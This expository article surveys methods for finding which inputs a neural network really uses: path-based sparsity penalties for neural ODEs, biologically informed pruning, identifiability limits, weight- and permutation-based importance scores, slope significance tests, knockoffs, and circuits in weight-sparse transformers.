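With q = 1 for the surviving weights and 0 for the rest, the PathReg penalty is 16 for the hub network and 4 for the parallel one. Lowering q from 1 to 0.9 on one input weight reduces the L0 penalty by 0.1 in either network. It reduces the PathReg penalty by 0.1 in the parallel network but by 0.4 in the hub network, where four paths run through that weight. PathReg therefore penalizes most strongly the weights that connect an input to many outputs.

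The full training objective is

prediction error + λ₀ × (PathReg) + λ₁ × (sum over all paths of the product of absolute weights)

The last term comes from C-NODE, which Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus introduced in *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* (2021). C-NODE alone needs a cut-off to decide which paths count as zero, whereas the gates produce exact zeros.

If the path products between an input and an output add up to zero, the output cannot depend on that input. But the sum can also be nonzero for an input that has no effect. In the hand-worked network whose four units cancel, the sum is 4 for x₂, which does not affect the output, and only 2 for x₁, which does.

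### Simulated motion, human motion and blood cells

Aliee and colleagues first compared the penalties on a simulated system of three variables. Its equations give each variable's acceleration in terms of the three positions and three velocities, so 18 links are possible, and 8 of them are real. The forecast error in the table is measured at times after the training data ends.

| Penalty | Weight sparsity | Feature sparsity | Forecast error |
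|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 47.9% | 0.0032 |
| L0 | 49.6% | 0.0% | 0.033 |
| LassoNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.040 |
| Group lasso | 6.0% | 61.1% | 0.0015 |
| C-NODE | 16.7% | 75.5% | 0.00041 |
| PathReg | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.00039 |

The L0 penalty removed half the weights but left every input connected to every output. The network trained with it made forecasts ten times worse than those of the network without a penalty. Group lasso removed few weights but many links between inputs and outputs. It was used with a separate network for each output, so dropping an input from one network removed exactly one link.

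Aliee and colleagues report that only C-NODE and PathReg learned the true system. But the system's equations leave out 10 of the 18 possible links, or 56%, so by that count a feature sparsity of 75.5% is too high for an exact match.

They next used recordings of people walking, waving and swinging a golf club, which tracked 31 points on the body in three dimensions. PathReg removed 84% of the weights and 71% of the links, compared with 17% and 8% for the L0 penalty. When the person waved with the left hand, PathReg kept only links between points on the left arm. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true equations. LassoNet had less than a fifth of PathReg's error on an unseen golf recording, but its links showed no meaningful relation to the important joints.

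The last dataset contained the activity of 529 genes in human bone marrow cells. Measuring a cell destroys it, so the researchers had to infer the order of the cells in time from how similar they were. They trained on one batch of cells and tested on four others. Without a penalty, the error rose from 0.033 on the training batch to between 0.22 and 1.56 on the others. With either the L0 penalty or PathReg, the error stayed below 0.08. Here the L0 penalty removed 84% of the weights and 80% of the links, so weight sparsity does sometimes lead to feature sparsity.

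The researchers also listed links between target genes that had no biological support. PathReg removed 89.5% of these unsupported links and 88.4% of all links. The L0 penalty removed 81.5% of the unsupported links and 79.6% of all links. Under both penalties, unsupported links were about 90% as common among the surviving links as among all possible links, so neither penalty was very selective.

Aliee and colleagues conclude that weight sparsity improves predictions when data are noisy or irregularly sampled but does not prevent a network from learning spurious dependencies. They find that feature sparsity can help recover the true dependencies. The best evidence for this comes from the simulated system, the only one of the three with known equations.

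### Why spurious links matter for interventions

A spurious link may do little harm while a system behaves as it did in the training data. The trouble starts when someone changes a variable from outside, for example with a drug that blocks a gene. Suppose the activity y of one gene follows

rate of change of y = x₁ − y

and another gene's activity x₂ always equals x₁, because the same transcription factor controls both. If x₁ and x₂ stay at 2, y settles at 2. A network that has learned x₂ − y makes exactly the same predictions. Now a drug holds x₂ at 0. The network predicts that y will fall to 0, but y stays at 2 because x₂ never affected it.

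Feature sparsity doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, since x₁ − y and x₂ − y have the same number of links. It only penalizes a network that uses both x₁ and x₂. As *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* points out, predicting the effect of an intervention requires the governing equations, and a low error on the observed curves does not guarantee that a network has found them.

### Prior knowledge as a tie-breaker

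Gene data leave many such ties. *Biologically informed NeuralODEs for genome-wide regulatory dynamics* (2024) describes PHOENIX, a neural ODE for gene activity, and reports that most solutions represent the correlations between genes accurately without necessarily reflecting how transcription factors are known to act. Hossain, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics*, use biological knowledge to choose among the solutions. Their method, DASH, takes a table P of likely regulatory links, which they derive from the DNA sequences that each transcription factor tends to bind. For a network with one layer of weights, the pruning score of each weight is

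(1 − λ) × |normalised weight| + λ × |entry in P|

DASH alternates between training the network and removing the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose two genes have identical activity, and training happens to give them weights of 0.6 and 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.5 weight first. But if P lists only the second gene as a regulator, with an entry of 1, then λ = 0.75 gives that gene a score of 0.875 and the other a score of 0.15, so DASH removes the 0.6 weight first.

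The prior can easily outweigh the data. If the normalised weights lie between 0 and 1 and P contains only zeros and ones, any λ above 0.5 ranks every listed link above every unlisted one, and the data affect only the order within each group. For two layers, DASH adjusts the scores so that their product across the layers resembles P.

Hossain and colleagues compared the surviving links with reference networks. For 350 simulated genes, the reference was the simulator's own network. For breast cancer and yeast, it came from laboratory measurements of where transcription factors bind. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real links a method keeps and the share of absent links it removes. Random pruning and keeping every link both score about 50%.

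| Method | Simulated genes | Breast cancer | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 51.8% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| PathReg | 61.9% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Repeated magnitude pruning | 61.7% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| SparseFlow (λ = 0) | 70.9% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| DASH (λ tuned) | 90.7% | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| Prior only (λ = 1) | 87.3% | 95.7% | 79.2% |

On the breast cancer data, SparseFlow removed 95.7% of the weights and DASH removed 92.7%, and their test errors were identical to three digits. But DASH's diagram agreed closely with the reference, while SparseFlow's agreed no better than chance, so a biologist could not have used sparsity or accuracy to decide which diagram to trust.

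DASH's 95.7% is nevertheless weak evidence that the network learned gene regulation from the patients. Tuning set λ to 0.995 for one layer and 0.95 for the other, so the scores came almost entirely from the prior, and the prior alone did just as well. The prior P and the reference both concern where transcription factors bind, so the result mainly reflects how well they agree.

The yeast result is more informative. With λ at 0.75, DASH beat the prior alone by 9 percentage points, so the data contributed. It also led by 2 points when scored against a separate reference built from experiments that perturbed transcription factors. These experiments are a better test of regulation, because a protein can bind next to a gene without changing the gene's activity.

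### When the prior is wrong

Hossain and colleagues warn that an incorrect prior could steer pruning towards the wrong model. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) tested a related risk. Their networks model signalling inside cells and allow connections only where a database lists an interaction. They added 100 false links at random to each network and trained 50 networks for each combination of three datasets and three strengths of a squared weight penalty.

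In seven of the nine combinations, the false links ended up with smaller weights overall than the listed ones. The exceptions were the two weaker penalties on one immune-cell dataset, where one of them also gave the best predictions. Tuning for accuracy on that dataset would therefore have selected networks that did not give the false links smaller weights. Nordenstorm and colleagues also looked for a cut-off below which they could safely delete all weights, but none worked across datasets and penalties. Training can at least shrink a false link in such a network, but it can't add a real one that the database lacks.

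### A case where pruning found the right inputs

Plain magnitude pruning sometimes succeeds without any prior knowledge. Zieliński and Hesthaven (2021), in *Discovery of Slow Variables in a Class of Multiscale Stochastic Systems*, simulated a system in which two slow variables, y₁ and y₂, lie hidden among fast random fluctuations. The network received ten coordinates, and the slow variables depend on four of them:

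y₁ = x₁ − x₃² and y₂ = x₂ − x₄²

The coordinates x₅ to x₁₀ are fast noise. For each state, the network had to predict the point left after the fast fluctuations average out. All the information had to pass through a middle layer of two units, so those units had to encode the two slow variables.

While training networks of three sizes, the researchers repeatedly removed a few percent of the smallest weights and biases from every layer except the middle and output layers. Every network lost all its connections from x₅ through x₁₀ and kept connections from x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. The first layer lost between 79% and 87% of its weights, more than any other layer.

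The system suits pruning well. All four relevant coordinates are necessary, and no other coordinate can replace one of them the way the wall temperature replaced the ledge temperature. The noise coordinates also vary independently of the slow variables. A weight on a noise coordinate generally adds error, so training tends to shrink it, whereas a weight on an always-black pixel doesn't affect the error. In these respects, the test is like adding random columns to a dataset.

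Prediction error was almost the same for all but the smallest network, so it was a poor guide to how well the networks had learned the slow variables. Zieliński and Hesthaven also used each network's gradients to check whether a small move in a fast direction left the two middle units unchanged, as it should. By this measure, the larger unpruned networks did worse than a small one, and pruning made the largest network the most accurate. The check works without knowledge of the slow variables, but it requires the fast directions, which the researchers could calculate from the noise in the system.

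### Sparse equations that data cannot identify

*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) proves that sparsity can make a system impossible to recover, even though a sparse system has fewer links to find than a dense one. The paper studies linear systems, where each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. Earlier work had shown that a single noise-free trajectory almost always determines all the weights, but that result assumes a dense system.

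In a hypothetical network of three genes, the activities x₁ and x₂ never change, and x₃ rises at the rate 2x₁. If x₁ starts at 1 and x₂ at 2, then x₃ rises by 2 per unit of time. The formulas 2x₁, x₂ and 4x₁ − x₂ all give this rate, so longer or more precise measurements can't distinguish them. The formulas 2x₁ and x₂ are equally sparse, and an L1 penalty would favor the wrong one, x₂, because its weight is 1 rather than 2. A new experiment that starts both genes at 1 would distinguish the three formulas, which would then give rates of 2, 1 and 3.

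This kind of ambiguity always arises when at least two variables have no inputs, not even from themselves. If each possible link is absent with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this happening among n variables is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − n pⁿ (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

For ten variables, the chance is 29% when p = 0.8 and 91% when p = 0.9. The true probability of ambiguity is at least as high, because ambiguity can also arise when every variable has an input.

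Casolo and colleagues prove that large random systems of n variables switch abruptly from almost always identifiable to almost never identifiable around a sparsity of 1 − ln(n)/n, or an average of ln(n) links per variable. The gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* has 1,222 genes in the version they cite, so the threshold is about seven links per gene, but the network's sparsity of about 99.9% leaves only about one.

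They also fitted simulated trajectories with two standard methods: a linear neural ODE with an L1 penalty, and SINDy, which uses regression and drops small coefficients. They looked only at fits that reproduced the trajectories well. These fits generally contained more errors about which links exist when the system was sparser. SINDy did better on small, extremely sparse systems, where dropping most coefficients is usually right.

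The theory covers linear systems without noise or outside influence, observed along one trajectory. Researchers who can choose the starting values can always identify such a system. Random disturbances often help too, because they push a system into states it would not otherwise visit. This may partly explain why pruning worked on the slow-variable system, where noise moved every coordinate. For general nonlinear systems, Casolo and colleagues cite results showing that identification requires trajectories covering essentially every possible state.

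### Pruning without claiming the true graph

Zou and Tian (2025), in *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs*, accept this limit in their work on blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. They start from the 2013 UVA-Padova model of how the body handles carbohydrates, insulin and glucose, replace its equations with small neural networks, and use its diagram to decide which quantities may influence which. By default they merge feedback loops into single nodes and add shortcuts past intermediate steps. They then give each link its own multiplier with an L1 penalty.

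A squared penalty on the networks' weights discourages the rescaling that Luo and Halabi warned about. Zou and Tian show that the two penalties together act like group lasso with each link's norm raised to the power 2/3, which pushes links toward zero more strongly when they are already close to it.

Zou and Tian tested the method on 342 recordings from 105 patients, predicting glucose for the hour after exercise began. It predicted better than networks without a physiological diagram and other ways of simplifying the diagram. They say they do not aim to recover the true causal graph, because flexible networks with different graphs can give equivalent models. Their pruned model dropped the feedback links for glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. This led them to hypothesize that these patients' weak glucagon response to low blood sugar may persist when exercise causes the low blood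 sugar, but they say such hypotheses need clinical validation.

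## Comparing ways to score and test inputs

A 2003 review in ecology compared eight ways to rank a neural network's inputs, but it used a real dataset, so nobody knew the true ranking. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) therefore tested the common methods on simulated data, where the true relationships were known.

The connection-weight method multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. The others identified only the few most important inputs, or none. Garson's method, which ecologists used most often, did worst.

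Both methods score inputs from the weights alone, and the earlier examples showed that weights don't reliably indicate which inputs matter. Working through both methods by hand shows when their scores can be trusted.

### Two scores computed from weights

Garson's method, from 1991, has three steps in the form that *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses:

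1. For each hidden unit, divide the absolute weight from each input by the total of all the absolute weights entering that unit. This gives the input's share of the unit.
2. Multiply the share by the absolute weight leaving the unit.
3. Add up each input's results over all the units and convert the totals to percentages.

The connection-weight method keeps the signs of the weights. For each input, it multiplies the weight into each hidden unit by that unit's outgoing weight, then adds up the products. *Variable importance using connection weights*, a manual page for the R package NeuralNetTools, notes that products with opposite signs can cancel, whereas Garson's method counts both in full.

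The table applies both methods to the hand-worked network whose four units cancel, so that its output is x₁ and it ignores x₂.

| Unit | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Outgoing weight | Share of x₂ | Product for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | −1 | −1 | −1 | ½ | 1 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| ReLU(−x₂) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The shares of x₂ add up to 3 out of 4, so Garson's method gives this unused input 75% of the importance. The products add up to 0 for x₂ and 2 for x₁, so the connection-weight method correctly gives x₂ no importance.

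In every ReLU network with one hidden layer that ignores x₂ at all values, the units' products (weight from x₂ times output weight) add up to zero. At two opposite points equally far from the origin, and far enough out, the biases no longer affect which units are on. Unless the direction to these points runs exactly along a fold, each unit with incoming weights is on at exactly one of them. The slope in the x₂ direction at each point is the sum of the products of the units that are on there. Since that slope is zero at both points, the products of all the units must add up to zero.

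A nonzero sum therefore proves that such a network uses the input somewhere, but possibly only outside the range of the data. In the earlier network with the silent unit 3 · ReLU(x₂ − 5), the sum is 3 for x₂ and 2 for x₁, although x₂ never affects the output on a training example. In deeper networks, a nonzero sum doesn't prove that the input is used at all, because a path through a unit that always outputs zero still adds its product to the sum.

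### When the products cancel but the input matters

A sum of zero does not show that an input is unused. Consider

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The products are 1 and −1, so the sum is zero, yet the output depends entirely on x. Adding a weak second input makes the ranking wrong as well:

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + 0.1 · ReLU(x₂) − 0.1 · ReLU(−x₂)

This network computes |x₁| + 0.1x₂. The connection-weight method gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.2. Garson's method gives them 91% and 9%, which reflects their influence on the output much better.

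The connection-weight method fails here because it measures an average slope. If the units have no biases and the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, each ReLU unit is on half the time, so the sum of products is exactly twice the network's average slope. The slope of |x| is −1 below zero and 1 above it, which averages to zero. If the activation functions are linear, the slope is the same everywhere and the sum equals the input's coefficient, as *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes. The method therefore suits targets that mostly rise or mostly fall with each input.

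This may help explain why later comparisons disagreed with the 2004 one. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws. In his simulations, Garson's method beat the connection-weight method in every sample. A comparison on simulated data shows which method works for the relationships the researchers chose to simulate.

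Scores can be misleading even when the target is simple and linear. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, Kingston, Maier and Lambert generated a time series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise. They compared a network that received only those three values with one that received the previous 15 values and had two hidden units.

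| Input | True coefficient | Score with 3 inputs | Score with 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step earlier | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps earlier | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps earlier | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 steps earlier | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 steps earlier | 0 | not included | 3.530 |

In the larger network, the two highest connection-weight scores belonged to inputs that do not appear in the equation. The two networks had almost the same error, 0.542 for the larger and 0.544 for the smaller. Saturation could explain the high scores. The unit tanh(3.5x + 10) changes by less than 0.00001 as x goes from −1 to 1, but the connection-weight method counts its weight of 3.5 in full.

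Kingston and colleagues used a randomisation test to remove the extra inputs. They shuffled the target values, retrained the network many times, and kept an input only if its real score exceeded 95% of the scores from shuffled targets. They repeated the test after each round of pruning. One training algorithm needed four rounds and another needed seven, and both ended with only the three correct inputs.

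Scores can also change between training runs. In *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, de Oña and Garrido (2014) trained 50 networks on a survey of bus passengers, changing only the starting weights. With the connection-weight method and a method based on slopes, an input's relative importance could range from 0% to 100%. They recommend averaging the scores over many networks, which made the rankings from different methods similar. As with the smelting cell, this agreement shows that the result is stable, but it could still be wrong.

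### Shuffling an input

*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) points out that weight scores also ignore the inputs' values. A pixel that is always black can score high because of weights left over from random initialization. Permutation importance avoids this problem by using the data. It shuffles one input's values among the examples, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much the network's error rises.

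Shuffling gives the right result in both hand-worked cases. In the cancelling network, shuffling x₂ changes nothing. For |x| with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, shuffling x raises the mean squared error from 0 to about 0.17.

Shuffling scores are unreliable when inputs are correlated, because shuffling creates combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men, who were not in its training data.

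A small network shows the effect. Suppose x₃ is always within 0.5 of x₁, and

f = x₁ + 3 · ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − 0.5)

The ReLU unit outputs zero on all real data. Shuffling can pair x₁ = −0.5 with x₃ = 0.6, which activates the unit and raises the network's output from −0.5 to 1.3. This makes x₃ appear important, although it affects the network's output only for input combinations that cannot occur.

Hooker and Mentch tested this on a linear target with ten inputs, where x₁ to x₅ had a coefficient of 1 and x₉ had a coefficient of 1.2. Permutation importance ranked the inputs correctly for neural networks with 20 hidden units when the inputs were independent. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked both above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉ too. Linear regression still gave the correct order, because a linear model behaves the same way outside the data as inside. The error therefore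 requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model. In a separate test, they trained 100 networks on similar data and found that the networks' predictions varied much more in regions without data.

### Redrawing or refitting

Two main methods avoid impossible combinations. One redraws the input from its conditional distribution, meaning the values that are plausible given the other inputs. The other drops the input, trains a new network without it, and compares the errors. A variant shuffles the input before training the new network, so that the number of inputs stays the same. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, these methods ranked the inputs in the same order.

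All of them take more work than shuffling. Refitting requires training another network for every input, and redrawing requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another. Hooker and Mentch made this point when they and Zhou ended the title of a later version of the paper with "There Is No Free Variable Importance".

These methods also measure something different, as the post office example shows. Suppose the postage equals the counter scale's reading, which has a variance of 1, and the kitchen scale's reading is the same value plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A network predicts the postage by averaging the two readings.

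| Test | Counter scale | Kitchen scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error after shuffling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rise in error after redrawing, given the other reading | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rise in the lowest possible error after dropping the input | 0.01 | 0 |

Shuffling shows that this network uses both scales equally. Redrawing and refitting show that only the counter scale adds information about the postage.

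Redrawing gives the kitchen scale a score of zero even if the network uses no other input. A fresh kitchen reading for the same parcel has different noise, but on average it is no worse than the old noise. The same is true of any redundant input, because once the other inputs are known, its real values are no better for prediction than redrawn ones. Error therefore rises after redrawing only if the network uses the input and the target depends on it given the other inputs. The result of refitting doesn't depend on which inputs the original network used, as long as training finds a good network each time.

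Correlated inputs each look less important under these tests. In the earlier network f = x₁ + x₂ with two nearly identical inputs, dropping either one and refitting hardly raises the error, but dropping both raises it a great deal. Hooker and Mentch know of no more reliable check than removing or shuffling inputs in pairs and retraining. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, there would be 306,936 pairs to test.

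Removing inputs one after another has a further drawback, which Pizarroso and colleagues mention: the result can depend on the order of removal.

### Testing slopes

Slopes offer a way to test inputs without retraining or shuffling. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, compute the slope of the network's output with respect to an input at every training example, square it, and take the average:

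λ = average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. λ is 1 for |x|, even though the average slope is zero. λ is 0 for the unused input of the cancelling network. λ depends only on the function, so different weights that compute the same function give the same λ.

A trained network rarely has a slope of exactly zero, because it fits some of the noise in its training data. Horel and Giesecke therefore work out how large λ would typically be if the target did not depend on the input, and call the input significant if λ is larger than that. Their theory makes several assumptions:

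- The network has one hidden layer of S-shaped units, which excludes ReLU.
- The number of hidden units grows with the number of examples, but not too fast.
- The true function is smooth, and there is a known limit on how strongly it can vary.
- The inputs have a positive probability density throughout a box-shaped region, an assumption like Dinh and Ho's.
- Training comes close enough to the best fit.

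Under these conditions, the network approaches the true function as the amount of data grows, so the test applies to the true function as well as to the network being tested. With limited data, the result may not carry over to the true function. In the post office example, λ is 0.25 for both scales because the network has not learned to ignore the kitchen scale.

Horel and Giesecke simulated eight independent inputs between −1 and 1, with the target

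y = 8 + x₁² + x₂x₃ + cos(x₄) + exp(x₅x₆) + 0.1x₇ + noise

The eighth input is irrelevant. The experiment trained a network with 25 hidden units on 100,000 examples and also measured how much the error rose after dropping each input and refitting.

| Input | Average squared slope | Rise in error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.31 | 0.089 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.33 | 0.112 |
| x₄ | 0.27 | 0.021 |
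| x₅ and x₆ | 0.48 | 0.130 |
| x₇ | 0.010 | 0.0035 |
| x₈ | 0.000004 | 0.000003 |

Both measures clearly separate x₈ from the rest, but they rank the relevant inputs differently. The curve x₁² is steep near −1 and 1, which gives x₁ the largest squared slope. Refitting instead measures how much of the target's variation is lost without an input, and x₁² varies less than x₂x₃. An importance ranking is therefore incomplete without the measure used to produce it.

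The first six inputs are relevant, but the true average slope for each is zero, so a standard test in a linear regression flagged each one in only 5% to 10% of 250 simulated datasets. The squared-slope test found all seven relevant inputs in every dataset.

The test did less well on false alarms. At the 5% level, it should flag an irrelevant input in about 5% of datasets. With one approximation to the distribution of λ, it flagged the irrelevant input x₈ in 35% of datasets, and with another, based on 500 random networks, it never flagged x₈. In another experiment, with correlated inputs, the second version flagged x₈ in 0.4% of datasets. However, x₈ was not correlated with any relevant input, so the experiment did not cover the situation that caused problems in the smelting-cell networks.

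On 76,247 house sales in California, the test found 64 of 68 inputs significant. With so much data, even a very small effect can be significant. One input, the month of sale, takes only twelve values and so does not meet the density assumption.

Slopes can miss an input that matters when the function changes in steps. If postage is one price below a kilogram and another above it, the slope is zero at almost every mass, even though the parcel's mass determines the price. Hooker and Mentch raise the same problem for thresholds that lie far from the observed data. Like weights, slopes depend on an input's units, so Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs.

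Later work adapts the test. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) uses shuffling to estimate the distribution of slopes expected by chance, which is hard to derive mathematically. It also tests whether a slope varies, which would indicate a nonlinear effect. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) can test an input's significance across all the data, within a subgroup or for a single example. An input that matters only when it is positive, for instance, would be significant for only some examples.

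### Knockoffs

Testing many inputs separately produces many false alarms. With 3,000 inputs of which 30 are relevant, testing each one at the 5% level would flag about 149 irrelevant inputs. Researchers may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected.

Knockoffs do this by giving every input a synthetic copy as a control. Swapping any of the inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution of inputs and copies unchanged, and the copies must contain no information about the target beyond what the originals contain.

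Columns of random noise, like those added to the Boston housing data, fail the first condition if the real inputs are correlated. A knockoff of the smelting cell's wall temperature would have the same correlation with the ledge temperature as the original. If a network used the wall temperature only because of that correlation, it would be equally likely to use the knockoff.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, built a network around this competition. It first combines each input x and its copy x̃ into a single number, zx + z̃x̃. The two weights start out equal, and training adjusts them. The combined numbers then enter an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers. For each input, the researchers compute

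W = (z·w)² − (z̃·w)²

where w is the sum of the products of the weights along all paths from the combined number to the output. A large positive W means that the original has beaten its copy.

For an irrelevant input, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are false. With a target rate q, the method selects every input whose W is at least t, where t is the smallest cut-off that satisfies

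(1 + number of inputs with W ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with W ≥ t) ≤ q

For example, if ten inputs have W ≥ t and one has W ≤ −t, the ratio is 2/10, which just meets a target of 20%.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, at a 20% target the method selects either at least five inputs or none. That makes it a poor fit for the smelting cell's alumina equation, which contains only two inputs.

The factor w is the connection-weight score again, so it has the same weakness. If the network computes |x|, both w and W are zero, and the method cannot select x. But a poor score affects the original and the copy equally, so it causes missed inputs without adding false selections.

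Lu and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 examples and a target rate of 20%. One output was a linear function of 30 inputs, and the other was half the cube of a weighted sum of ten inputs. For comparison, they fed the inputs and copies into an ordinary network without the pairing layer.

| Inputs | Target | DeepPINK: false selections | DeepPINK: relevant inputs found | Ordinary network: false selections | Ordinary network: relevant inputs found |
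|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Linear | 5% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| 50 | Cubic | 13% | 98% | 17% | 89% |
| 200 | Linear | 4% | 99% | 11% | 100% |
| 200 | Cubic | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | Linear | 5% | 97% | 11% | 43% |
| 3,000 | Cubic | 5% | 100% | 5% | 31% |

DeepPINK stayed below the target rate in every setting and found nearly all the relevant inputs. The ordinary network usually stayed below the target rate but often missed most of the relevant inputs. Its rate reached 29% in the linear test with 400 inputs, although this could be chance, since each setting had 20 repetitions. In both tests the outcome rises or falls steadily with each relevant input, so the experiments do not show how DeepPINK would handle a U-shaped effect.

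Knockoffs, like refitting, test whether the target depends on an input once the others are known. Their guarantee holds for any relationship between the inputs and the target, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the inputs, as *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) explains. If the counter scale were missing from the data, the kitchen scale would count as a correct selection.

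Near-duplicates are still a problem, but here they cause the method to miss inputs. If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and the method treats them alike, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The network then has little basis for weighting the original more heavily than its copy, so the method will often select neither input.

Lu and colleagues constructed their copies for normally distributed inputs. They also applied the method to HIV mutations, which are either present or absent and so cannot be normally distributed. For one drug it selected 18 mutations, all already on a list of mutations associated with treatment by that class of drug. This is encouraging, but the theory does not guarantee such results when the inputs aren't normally distributed.

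### Recent work

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) address both impossible combinations and the construction of copies. They propose a measure based on conditional distributions and knockoffs that use a Gaussian transformation. They report mathematical and numerical evidence that these approaches reduce or eliminate the need for a model to predict outside its data. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) combines knockoffs with simplification of the network itself.

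*GRIP2* (2026) presents another knockoff method for deep networks and also measures how stable the selections are. It repeats the selection with the same relevant inputs but new noise and new starting weights. For each pair of runs, stability is the number of inputs selected in both divided by the number selected in either. If one run selects x₁, x₂ and x₃ and another selects x₂, x₃ and x₄, the stability is 2/4, or 0.5. The paper also tests versions of the methods, including one of DeepPINK, that average importance scores over several random seeds, much as de Oña and Garrido recommended for weight scores.

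## Surviving weights in sparse language models

A language model's inputs are tokens, or short pieces of text, and almost any token matters in some context. The useful question is therefore which surviving weights contribute to a given task. One hope was that pruning would make these weights easy to identify by removing all the unnecessary ones.

Jonathan Frankle and David Bau tested this idea in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) and found that pruning ResNet-50 did not make its units easier to interpret. They counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions where it responded most strongly overlapped enough with areas labelled with a single concept, such as an object or a texture. The number of interpretable units among the last 2,048 held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained.

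In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang looked for circuits, small sets of units that reproduce a vision transformer's decisions about one class of image. Pruning did not make these circuits smaller. They contained 15.0% of the units on average in the dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned ones. The circuits did include weights that matter. When pruning removed 70% of the weights without retraining, accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Zhang suggests that pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, whereas training with sparse weights can organise the computation differently.

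### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* takes the second approach. In this November 2025 study, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a weight could return if an update made it large enough.

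Some weights may survive only because of how this procedure works. It keeps the largest weights, but size is a poor guide to importance when units are rescaled or many small weights add up. Gao and colleagues also kept at least four weights on every hidden unit, or neuron, so that fewer neurons would stop working. They suspect that this rule keeps some irrelevant neurons working.

### From surviving weights to a circuit

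The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs it:

1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention layer (which moves information between tokens), or a single number that a layer reads or writes.
2. Fix each switched-off node at its average value over the training text.
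3. Leave the model's weights alone and train the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node that stays on.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The circuit consists of the remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them. Using averages serves the same purpose as correcting the bias after deleting a weight.

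One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer of the circuit for this task, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head gives each earlier token a score based on the first neuron and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then uses those shares to average a number based on the second neuron across the tokens. This picks out the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

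Suppose the score is 4 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens. The shares are proportional to e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and 1, so the opening quote gets 54.6/64.6, or 85%. If the type is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for everything else, the head outputs 0.85 for a double quote and −0.85 for a single quote. The sign determines which closing quote becomes more likely.

This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them are not part of the explanation. Sparse training leaves all 41 weights nonzero, and only the test for this task identifies the 9 that belong to the explanation. The other 32 may serve different tasks or none.

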